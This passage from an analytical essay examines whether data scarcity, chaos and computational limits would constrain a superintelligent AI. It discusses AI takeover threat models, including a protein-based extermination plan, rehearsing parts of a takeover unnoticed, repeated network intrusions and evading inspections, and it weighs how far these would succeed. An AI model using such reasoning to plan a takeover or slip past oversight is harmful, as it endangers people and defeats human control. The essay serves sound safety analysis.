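| Took the tablet | 40 | 10 |
| Did not take it | 10 | 40 |

One explanation is that the tablet works and raises the chance of recovery from 20 to 80 per cent. Another is that it does nothing, and doctors gave it only to the half of the patients who had a mild form of the illness. In that case, 80 per cent of mild cases and 20 per cent of severe cases recover with or without the tablet. Both explanations predict exactly this table, and observing a million patients treated in the same way would not distinguish them. But if the hospital gave everyone the tablet, 80 of the next hundred patients would recover under the first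 explanation and only 50 under the second.

The causal hierarchy theorem, which the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved around 2020, generalises the example. It uses Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question: what we observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened had things gone differently. For almost every causal model (the exceptions have measure zero), complete knowledge of what we observe leaves some questions about interventions unanswered. More intelligence does not help, because models that give different answers to those questions fit every observation equally well.

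This is a hard limit that already constrains people, and doctors run into it all the time. But it applies only when an investigator has observations and no further assumptions, and real investigators usually have some. If the records also showed how ill each patient had been, and included some mildly ill patients who didn't take the tablet, a comparison of similar patients might settle the matter. Sometimes an accident can take the place of an experiment, as when a supplier runs out of the drug for a month. Much of what an AI can read is also already the result of experiments. A published drug trial reports what happened when somebody intervened, so readers can learn from it without repeating it.

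Genewein and colleagues note that records of what other people did can be causally insufficient for learning to make decisions. For example, a general may have retreated because of a report that never reached the archive. A reader who copies the retreat without knowing about the report would be wrong about when to retreat.

### The falling apple

The best-known argument that intelligence needs almost no data is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern visible only from Earth. The flickering carries one bit a second for about a month and a half, about four million bits in all, and then stops for ten years. By the time the third such message arrives, people have worked out much of the physics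 of the senders' universe. Much later, when only three days have passed for the senders, who think far more slowly, people trick them and escape into their universe.

In Yudkowsky's story, humanity plays the part of the AI. He concludes that even Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit but thinks it is very far away. He grants that one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity reveals nothing about it.

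The arithmetic supports him up to a point. 8,000 bits that each halve the possibilities could pick out one theory among 2<sup>8,000</sup>, and a single photograph contains far more bits than that. The dispute is about how many of those bits carry information about gravity.

*Could a superintelligence deduce*, a reply by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that an AI could learn little physics from a video of falling apples. The first two or three frames would tell it a great deal, perhaps even that solid objects exist and move in three dimensions, but later frames would quickly add less, and frame 21 would add hardly anything to the first twenty. A bigger problem is that the video contains no visible trace of the force the AI is trying to discover. In Newton's theory, two apples attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than another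 apple half a metre away pulls on it. The apples in the video fall side by side at the same rate without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object below the picture is about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in it. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

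General relativity is even harder to infer, because it differs from Newton's theory only in effects such as a slight irregularity in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight that passes close to the Sun. Astronomers needed telescopes and a solar eclipse to find these effects. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. Such data have to be collected deliberately. To catch readers out, titotal also used computer graphics for the essay's pictures of the apple and the grass, and the software that made them does not include general relativity, so it cannot be discovered from them.

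The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would consider general relativity, perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. In that weak sense he is right about an ideal reasoner, since Solomonoff's method includes every computable theory before it has seen any frames. But to build something with the theory, the AI would need a reason to prefer it to its rivals, and titotal argues convincingly that the frames would not provide one. This does not refute Yudkowsky's broader point that people learn far less from their data than they could.

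*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes several attempts to train language models only on old texts and see whether they rediscover later science. One researcher used texts from before 1900 and then told the model about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but it mostly failed and imitated the phrasing of old physics books. In a different experiment, a team that included Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

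These failures reveal more about particular training methods than about intelligence. The orbits were enough to infer the correct law, as Newton did from observations of one solar system. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, makes a similar point about Einstein, who formulated general relativity when very little experimental evidence called for it. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concludes that such discoveries require a leap to a new explanation, which he thinks language models are structurally unable to make. That is a strong claim, given that language models have since produced new concepts in mathematics, if not yet in physics. Einstein's example also weakens the case for limits on learning, because it shows that a mind can sometimes go very far beyond its data. Still, he started from Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations and other people's geometry, and the theory won general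 acceptance only after the eclipse measurements of 1919.

### When calculation can replace experiment

The apple example is artificial, as titotal admits, because no real AI would be as constrained as one that has seen only two pictures. Any AI with internet access can look up general relativity. A later essay by titotal therefore asks what an AI could do if it already knew every law of physics that matters in daily life. Such an AI still could not calculate most of the consequences of those laws.

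In principle, one equation gives the band gap of a crystal, a property that determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. But the equation has to track every electron's relation to every other. For table salt, with 28 electrons in the basic unit and space divided into only ten points in each direction, writing down the state takes 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead. A fast one that took a minute for 100 electrons would need about 16 hours for 1,000, and it often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. A much better one would need nearly two years for 1,000 electrons, and it is still off by 8 per cent for diamond. Laboratories still measure band gaps because no known method of calculation guarantees an accurate answer.

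A superintelligence might find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that approximations can save an enormous amount of computation where exact calculation is infeasible. It predicts shapes using patterns it learned from known structures, without solving the underlying physics. Laboratories had measured more than 100,000 of those structures over several decades, so AlphaFold also shows how past experiments can make future predictions possible.

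The essay then examines a takeover plan that Yudkowsky once described as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. The AI orders proteins by email and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins assemble into tiny factories, which build machines that kill everyone at the same moment. The physicist thinks there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one step would be impossible without extensive experiments, but stresses that this figure is a guess. The guess is plausible, though the plan is unusually demanding because it requires unproven technology to work almost perfectly at the first attempt. The physicist does not rule out world domination, but concludes that experiments would slow the AI down, leave room for mistakes and give people a chance to discover the plan, so unexplained experiments are worth watching for.

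### Does data limit self-improvement?

The same reasoning bears on the idea that an AI could become superintelligent by rewriting its own program. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

*I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If *O* rises in proportion to *I* while *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows linearly and there is no explosion.

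To find out which case is more likely, Benthall looks at prediction, which hacking, persuasion and most other routes to power would require. A system can improve its predictions in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it can't tell which ones are better without data. And it can get more informative data, but only by interacting with the world. Rewriting its own program could therefore improve its predictions only by a limited amount, and Benthall suggests that people worried about AI should pay attention to who can collect and store data.

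Benthall himself says that the argument is not decisive. Its weakness is that the limit may be far off. Present systems are nowhere near perfect calculation, so the first two kinds of improvement alone could take an AI well past human ability before data became the constraint. An AI also isn't limited to working on itself. He grants that it could acquire hardware and data and notes that this depends on its surroundings, so his conclusion depends on how hard it would be for an AI to get them.

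In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. They became capable quickly because they absorbed knowledge that billions of people had accumulated over millennia of observation and trial. They have now absorbed most of it. Heylighen argues that a system cannot understand the world much more deeply than its existing data allow, however much it works on itself. To get new data, it must interact with the world through instruments, robots and people. He thinks no AI could do this alone, and he expects humans and machines to learn together.

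Heylighen is surely right that reflection cannot replace observation forever. But the rest of the argument depends mostly on the word "alone". An AI that runs laboratories for its customers, or reads the output of their satellites and sensors, can use those instruments without owning them. Heylighen also accepts that neural networks can find patterns in existing data that people have missed, such as the molecular causes of cancers. How much remains to be found there is unknown.

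*Limits to Learning*, an essay on an online forum, applies the argument directly to takeover. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days because it could play against itself, which gave it practically unlimited data. An AI can't generate data about the real world this way, so it would have to learn how to take over by trying and "conspicuously failing".

The Spanish conquest of Mexico partly supports this. Cortés had lived in the Caribbean for about fifteen years and helped conquer Cuba before he sailed for Mexico. Cuba had no empire like that of the Aztecs, but his experience there was still useful in Mexico. An AI could likewise practise parts of a takeover separately, by breaking into simulated networks, negotiating contracts and reading every surviving account of a coup, without anyone recognising these as rehearsals. But it could not practise the whole operation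 against people who knew what it was trying to do.

### Which delays remain

The general reply to all these arguments is that an AI can search existing records, ask questions and run experiments instead of relying on thought alone. It can do these things on a scale that no human scientist can match. Its copies could run tests in many places at once and, as Genewein and colleagues point out, share the results with almost no loss.

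Running experiments in parallel saves the most time when they don't depend on one another. If a team has a thousand candidate designs and each test takes a week, testing them one by one takes about 19 years, while a thousand test benches would finish in a week. The saving disappears when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten rounds of three months each take two and a half years, even with ten thousand laboratories. Better reasoning might cut ten rounds to three by choosing more informative tests, but it can't make a round shorter than the process under study. Cells take time to divide, metals take time to corrode, and a study of whether patients survive for five years takes five years. Researchers can look for an early sign instead, such as a marker in the blood, but they must first have established that the sign is reliable.

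These delays would matter more if AI trained on human concepts could not form new ones from raw data, a hypothesis that Genewein and colleagues discuss and regard as an open question. AI might then have to discover new concepts as people did, through slow contact with the physical world, and its progress would depend on the speed of empirical science.

Learning depends on feedback as much as on speed. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites research by the psychologist James Shanteau on which professions develop real expertise. Weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots do, but stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and clinical psychologists mostly do not, even after long careers, because they rarely face the same problem twice and seldom find out promptly whether they were right. The same is true of some judgements a takeover would require,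 such as whether a general will obey an order. An AI would also have trouble with these, though it could pool experience from far more cases than any analyst sees in a lifetime. Sotala concludes that the limits on prediction are real, but that nothing about them implies humans are close to reaching them.

The remaining delays are much longer for some routes to power than for others. An agent can learn within seconds whether an attempt to break into a computer network has worked, and within minutes of conversation whether an argument has persuaded one person. Developing a new weapon often involves several failed tests, each of which takes time and leaves evidence that an inspector could find.

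## How far ahead can chaotic systems be predicted?

An agent can learn a system's laws from experiments, but for some systems the laws are not enough to predict what happens next. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so two almost identical starts soon lead to very different outcomes. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

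Chaos doesn't require randomness. One chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part and repeats. From 0.3, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. From 0.301, it runs 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264, 0.528, 0.056. The gap between the sequences doubles at each step through the seventh, when it reaches 0.128, and at the eighth step one is at 0.8 and the other at 0.056.

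The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast such gaps grow. After a time *t*, a small initial error ε has become roughly ε*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>. In the doubling example, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A forecast remains useful until its error reaches δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting ε*e*<sup>λ*T*</sup> equal to δ and solving for *T* gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

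*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly 2025) gives the same formula with an extra constant inside the logarithm. To extend *T* by one unit of time, a forecaster must divide the initial error by *e*<sup>λ</sup>, however long the horizon already is. Because these factors multiply, if one more day requires halving the error, ten more days require an error about a thousand times smaller, and twenty more days require one about a million times smaller.

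The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts puts it at less than a second for most chaotic activity in neurons, but probably at least 100,000 years for the slow churning of the Earth's mantle. A chaotic system can therefore be predictable for as long as people need.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculated the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball machine in an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Three disks of radius *R* = 2 centimetres stand in a triangle, with gaps of *L* = 5 centimetres between them. The ball moves without friction, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Suppose the ball arrives at a disk a small distance *d* off target.

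1. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a spot where the surface points in a slightly different direction. The difference is an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
2. The rebound doubles that angle, so the ball leaves at least 2*d*/*R* off course.
3. The ball travels at least *L* before it meets the next disk, so it arrives there at least 2*dL*/*R* off target.

With these measurements 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the diameter of an atom, has become 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of one might miss it.

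| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.4 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| Diameter of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 22 |

A measurement accurate to the diameter of an atom is a million times more precise than one accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, but it extends the prediction by only eight or nine bounces.

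Heninger treats the diameter of an atom as the smallest possible error, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. This limit is too pessimistic for something as heavy as a pinball. A rough calculation for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second gives a quantum limit near 10⁻¹⁷ metres, the last row of the table. However, the disks consist of vibrating atoms, so 12 bounces is still a reasonable practical limit. The correction also makes little difference to the argument, since seven more powers of ten add only ten bounces.

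Large gains in precision extend predictions only a little, but that could still matter in a contest. A player who can judge the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces ahead, while a machine that measured it to the diameter of an atom could predict about twelve.

### From chaos to skill ceilings

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what intelligence can achieve. No agent can know the present state of the world exactly, because instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, and heat and quantum effects add noise. Chaos amplifies this uncertainty until the forecast is useless. An agent that can't predict the results of its actions can't base a plan on them. So wherever success depends on predicting a chaotic system beyond its horizon, skill has a low ceiling and greater intelligence brings little benefit.

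This does rule out one kind of takeover story. In AI Impacts' version, an AI confined to a box says something that makes its operator use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point it would depend on a chaotic system. But AI Impacts also notes that few people's concerns about AI depend on stories like this one.

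Heninger and Johnson don't think chaos makes intelligence useless. They expect that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic motion that people have missed, and they accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable. AI Impacts thinks people with specialised AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

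The argument is that prediction is limited, and that this in turn limits skill. Weather is the best test of the first claim because meteorologists have spent decades comparing their forecasts with what happened.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast to work by Jule Charney and colleagues in 1966. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested that forecasts could never reach much beyond two weeks. Later models raised this limit only modestly. One study found that reducing errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other studies put the limit at about 17 days there and more than 20 in the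 tropics.

In pinball, greater precision always lets us predict somewhat further ahead, but this may not be true of the atmosphere. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer 2024) explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Errors in the position of a large storm double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still.

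Suppose that a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast seven days ahead. Boxes half the size would let it follow smaller features, but errors in those features might grow twice as fast, so the improvement would add only three and a half days. Halving the boxes again would add half as much again, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

In the horizon formula, λ rises as ε shrinks, so *T* stays finite however small the initial error. Palmer calls this the "real butterfly effect", to distinguish it from the milder kind of chaos in which a small enough error allows a forecast of any length. The argument is plausible, but when Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property.

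Simulations support it, however. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran a conventional physics-based model with smaller and smaller starting errors. Until the errors were about a tenth of their present size, each reduction extended the forecast horizon by about the same amount. After that, the gains shrank and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept.

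The best weather forecasts are currently useful for about nine or ten days. If the limit is about two weeks, even a superintelligence could add only a few days. Weather meets the first two conditions for an argument from limits, because there is probably a hard limit and it is not far above human ability.

### Forecasts beyond 30 days

Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit using GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast the weather from past records. They compared GraphCast's forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the model to find small changes to the starting state that would have made each forecast more accurate, and repeated the process many times.

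Adjusting the starting states cut the average error after ten days by 86 per cent and improved every forecast. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, with starting states adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, some skill remained until day 33. The forecasts stayed good enough for practical use for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting states required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, and present their result as proof that such starting states exist, leaving open whether anyone could find them in advance. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, so the adjusted states could have been closer to the truth.

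But the existence of a good starting state doesn't show that a system is predictable. In the doubling example, suppose we write "heads" whenever the number is at least one half and "tails" whenever it is less. For any series of coin tosses, some starting number reproduces the whole series, and anyone who has already seen the tosses can work out that number, but this doesn't make the tosses predictable.

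The weather result is more impressive than this, because the adjusted states contained only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the weather data they had to match. GraphCast must have learned a great deal about how weather develops. But the adjustment used data from day 30, so some of the information in the forecast for that day came from the weather it was meant to predict.

Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted starting states to another good model, Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes about the atmosphere, Pangu-Weather should have benefited about as much as GraphCast did. Its error after four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could not use all of the adjusted information, which may explain part of the difference, but much of GraphCast's gain probably came from cancelling out its own errors.

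### The missing butterfly effect

AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig tested six of them by changing the starting state by a thousandth of today's typical error. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, the small errors grew so slowly that, with good enough measurements, forecasts could apparently reach any distance ahead. In others, the errors grew quickly at first, but only because of numerical noise. For two of these models, the noise disappeared when the researchers used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

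Newer models have a similar weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied four that each produce a range of forecasts rather than one. They correctly showed errors spreading to larger scales but struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of the smallest errors.

Vonich and Hakim interpret this differently. Their forecasts followed the real atmosphere, not a simulated one, so they suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. In that case, the missing butterfly effect might not be a defect.

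*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that makes this less likely. It argues that AI models miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed something close to it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. A model trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of clouds and eddies without following each one, so it avoids the errors that following them would bring.

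If this is right, the quality that makes AI models good at ten-day forecasts also makes them poor tools for estimating the ultimate limit. The two-week estimate is less secure than it was, but no one has yet beaten it by a wide margin with a single forecast made in advance. Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, the horizon would only extend to about a month, which is still far too short to predict next year's weather.

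AI forecasting also shows that an estimate of a limit can be badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next, so its result applies only to that method. AI models manage with about 40 years of records, partly because they learn general patterns instead of looking for a match.

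### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection to the argument from chaos is that it would rule out human planning too. If chaos is everywhere, and planning requires predictions that chaos makes impossible, then people should not have been able to build cities on hurricane coasts or travel to the Moon, but they have done both.

This refutes any claim that chaos makes ambitious plans impossible in general. It is consistent with Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that performance on particular tasks has a low upper limit, which humans face too.

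Nothing in chaos theory supports the idea that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Someone could defend the stronger conclusion by assuming that they have, because a superintelligence would then have only chaos left to study. That would explain why chaos would stop an AI when it has not stopped humans, but it would also mean that human science was about to run out of discoveries.

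Weather forecasting is evidence that people have not yet reached the limits of predicting chaotic systems. Meteorologists had been improving their physical models for about seventy years when AI models trained on existing records began to outperform the best of those models at forecasts of up to ten days. If one of the most closely studied chaotic systems still had patterns to find, less studied ones probably have many more.

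### Predicting the odds

An agent that can't predict exactly what will happen may still be able to predict how often different things will happen. Weather services run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and count how many produce, for example, a flood. Palmer describes how relief agencies now use these probabilities. They decide in advance how high the risk of a disaster must be for them to act, and when a forecast exceeds that level, they send food and medicine before the disaster happens.

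Probabilities are especially useful to an agent that can try many times. Suppose an AI makes a thousand independent attempts to break into different computer networks, each with a one per cent chance of success. It can't tell which attempts will work, but the chance that at least one does is greater than 99.99 per cent.

Statistical predictions are much less help with an event that happens only once. An AI that gives a coup a 60 per cent chance of success still faces a 40 per cent chance of exposure, and it may not get another opportunity. In some chaotic systems even the odds may be unpredictable because, as Heninger and Johnson point out, the statistics themselves can change chaotically or depend on exactly how the system started.

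### Control by feedback

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature, corrects any error and measures again. The same method can keep a chaotic system on course, because the controller only has to predict what will happen before its next correction.

In the pinball example, a player who wanted to keep the ball on a planned path for 100 bounces without touching it again would have to know its starting position to within about 10⁻⁷² metres, which is physically meaningless. If the player could instead nudge the ball after every bounce and place it to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the next nudge would reduce it to a tenth again. With these corrections, the ball could stay on course for even a million bounces.

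Engineers use feedback to control unstable or chaotic systems. Fusion experiments, for example, use fast-acting magnets to hold plasma in position, although turbulence makes its detailed motion unpredictable. Chaos can even make control easier, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives two conditions for this kind of control. The controller must be able to influence the system in the same way as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and act faster than the Lyapunov time. Someone steering the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust the seeding every day. If the important disturbances were the movements of single atoms inside a person's brain, nobody could correct them from outside, although this would not necessarily make the person hard to persuade.

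Controlling a chaotic system through feedback requires sensors and ways to act in the right places, and an AI that has not yet gained power may have few of either. It would also have to keep intervening, which would give people repeated chances to notice, while its opponents made corrections of their own. These difficulties would shrink as the AI gained power, so chaos is a greater obstacle to taking control than to keeping it.

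### Avoiding the chaotic parts

An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Professional pinball players, for example, avoid the chaotic parts of the board. According to Heninger, they usually catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

Military planners do something similar. The Normandy landings of 1944, the largest seaborne invasion in history, needed suitable tides and moonlight, which astronomers could calculate long in advance. Nobody could forecast the weather that far ahead, so the Allied planners chose a period of several days and left the exact date open. They then needed only a short-range weather forecast to settle the date, and General Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day when forecasters warned of a storm on 5 June.

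An AI seeking power through computer networks would face very little chaos of this kind. Engineers design digital circuits to restore a slightly wrong voltage to a clean 0 or 1, so small errors disappear instead of growing. An intruder still has to anticipate what defenders will do, but small physical disturbances in the machines will rarely upset its plan. Chaos alone therefore cannot block every route to power. On other routes, a chaotic step would stop an AI only if the AI could not avoid the step, correct its effects, or improve its odds by trying again.

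People could, however, add unpredictability on purpose. Heninger notes that some pinball machines release extra balls once a player has used the safe ramps a few times, and guesses that the designers wanted to bring the chaos back. Data centre inspectors could choose when to visit using a device that measures radioactive decay. An AI that knew the procedure could calculate how likely an inspection was on any given day, but it could not predict the date, however intelligent it was.

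## What do logic and computational complexity rule out?

Chaos limits prediction because nobody can measure the present exactly. Logic and the theory of computation set limits that would apply even to an agent with perfect measurements. Mathematicians have proved some of these limits, but others are only conjectures. In October 2026, AI models showed that one of the most widely used conjectures was false.

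### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

In 1931 Gödel found a way to turn statements about proofs into statements about whole numbers. This let him construct a sentence of arithmetic, usually called G, that is true exactly when it has no proof from a chosen list of axioms. If the axioms proved G, G would be false, and they would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms prove only truths, they can't prove G, and G is therefore true. Gödel also proved, in a second theorem, that a consistent list of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

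So no machine can derive every truth about whole numbers from one fixed list of axioms. But a truth that can't be derived from one list may follow from a stronger one. In 1944, for example, Reuben Goodstein used ideas from the theory of infinite sets to prove that certain sequences of numbers, which can grow enormously at first, always fall back to zero. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that this result can't be derived from the standard axioms of arithmetic alone.

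The philosopher John Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that the theorem limits machines but not people, because a person can see that G is true although a machine working from the axioms can't prove it. If they were right, every AI would have a permanent weakness that humans lack. However, a person can be sure of G only by being sure that the axioms are consistent, and a machine that added their consistency as a further axiom could prove G too. Incompleteness has not stopped machines from doing advanced mathematics either. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an extension of one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and soon afterwards settled a problem from the 1970s.

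Gödel's theorem sets a hard limit on what a formal system can prove, but it is difficult to see how that would limit an AI's power. Nobody has described a step in a takeover that depends on proving an unprovable statement.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing's theorem about halting has a short proof. Suppose somebody wrote a program H that could read any program, together with its input, and always determine correctly whether it would eventually halt. A mischievous programmer could then write a program D, which works like this:

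1. D reads the text of some program.
2. It uses H to find out whether that program would halt if its input were its own text.
3. If H's answer is yes, D runs for ever. If the answer is no, D halts.

When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. It doesn't stop anyone from finding out whether a particular program halts, which is easy for most programs that people write on purpose. Anyone can also find out whether a program halts within a billion steps by running it for that many.

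In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result beyond halting. He proved that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no method can determine for every program whether it has that property. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a password checker. No general method can establish whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, and it does not rule out methods that are right about most programs or that sometimes give no answer.

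For computer security, this means that neither attackers nor defenders can have a method that finds every flaw in every program. The theorem hinders defenders more, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender wants to remove them all. But defenders can choose which programs to run, an advantage that the theorem does not cover.

### Can an agent compute its own prediction horizon?

The formula for the prediction horizon is useful only to an agent that knows how fast errors grow. Ganguly combines chaos with the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that no agent can compute its own horizon for every chaotic environment. It would have to check, for every length of time and every starting state, whether its forecasts stay within the tolerated error. Ganguly holds that this requires an endless simulation, and that deciding whether the error ever becomes too large is a version of the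 halting problem. The agent must also include itself in its model of the world, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what it can prove about its own reasoning.

This is only a sketch of a proof. A complete proof would have to show how to convert any program into a chaotic system whose horizon reveals whether the program halts, and Ganguly asserts this connection without constructing it. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Ganguly's own inequality, which makes errors grow at least as fast as the horizon formula assumes. The horizon can then be no longer than the formula gives, so an agent that knew the growth rate would have only a finite period to check, whereas the halting problem is hard because the wait for a program to halt may never end.

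The general conclusion may still be true, since an arbitrary environment could contain a computer running an arbitrary program, but it would make little difference in practice. Meteorologists have no theorem for how far ahead they can forecast, so they estimate it by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed. An AI could do the same for any system it could observe repeatedly, but not for one it encounters only once, such as a war.

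### Problems that are easy to check but hard to solve

For many problems, a computer would be certain to find a solution if it had enough time. Complexity theorists study how that time grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in a time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which some method can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

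The standard example is called 3-SAT. Suppose there are three switches, A, B and C, and four rules:

| Rule | The only setting that breaks it |
|---|---|
| A is on, or B is on, or C is on | All three off |
| A is off, or B is off, or C is on | A and B on, C off |
| A is off, or B is on, or C is off | A and C on, B off |
| A is on, or B is off, or C is off | B and C on, A off |

The problem is to determine whether any setting obeys all the rules. Three switches have only eight settings, and each rule excludes one, which leaves four, including the one with only C on. But each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so ten switches have 1,024, and 300 have about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking one proposed setting is still easy, because it only requires reading through the rules.

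3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Chip design, timetables and logistics produce problems of this kind. If P and NP are different, no intelligence has a fast method that solves all of them.

This would be a worst-case result. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle chip-design problems with millions of variables, because real problems have structure that the hardest ones lack. Even random problems are mostly manageable, and the hardest ones cluster around a ratio of about 4.3 rules per variable. Problems with far fewer rules nearly always have a solution that is easy to find, and those with far more nearly always have none.

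A planner can also accept an imperfect answer. In the table, each rule excludes one setting in eight, so setting every switch by tossing a coin would satisfy seven-eighths of such rules on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better share, even when it is possible to satisfy every rule. But this limit concerns the hardest cases. An army moving supplies needs a good route for this week's convoys, and finding one doesn't require a method guaranteed to work on every possible map.

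### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a more precise conjecture about how hard 3-SAT is, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that every method takes at least about 2<sup>*sn*</sup> steps on the hardest problems with *n* variables, where *s* is a fixed number above zero. If the hypothesis is true, better methods might lower the exponent, but they could never remove the exponential growth.

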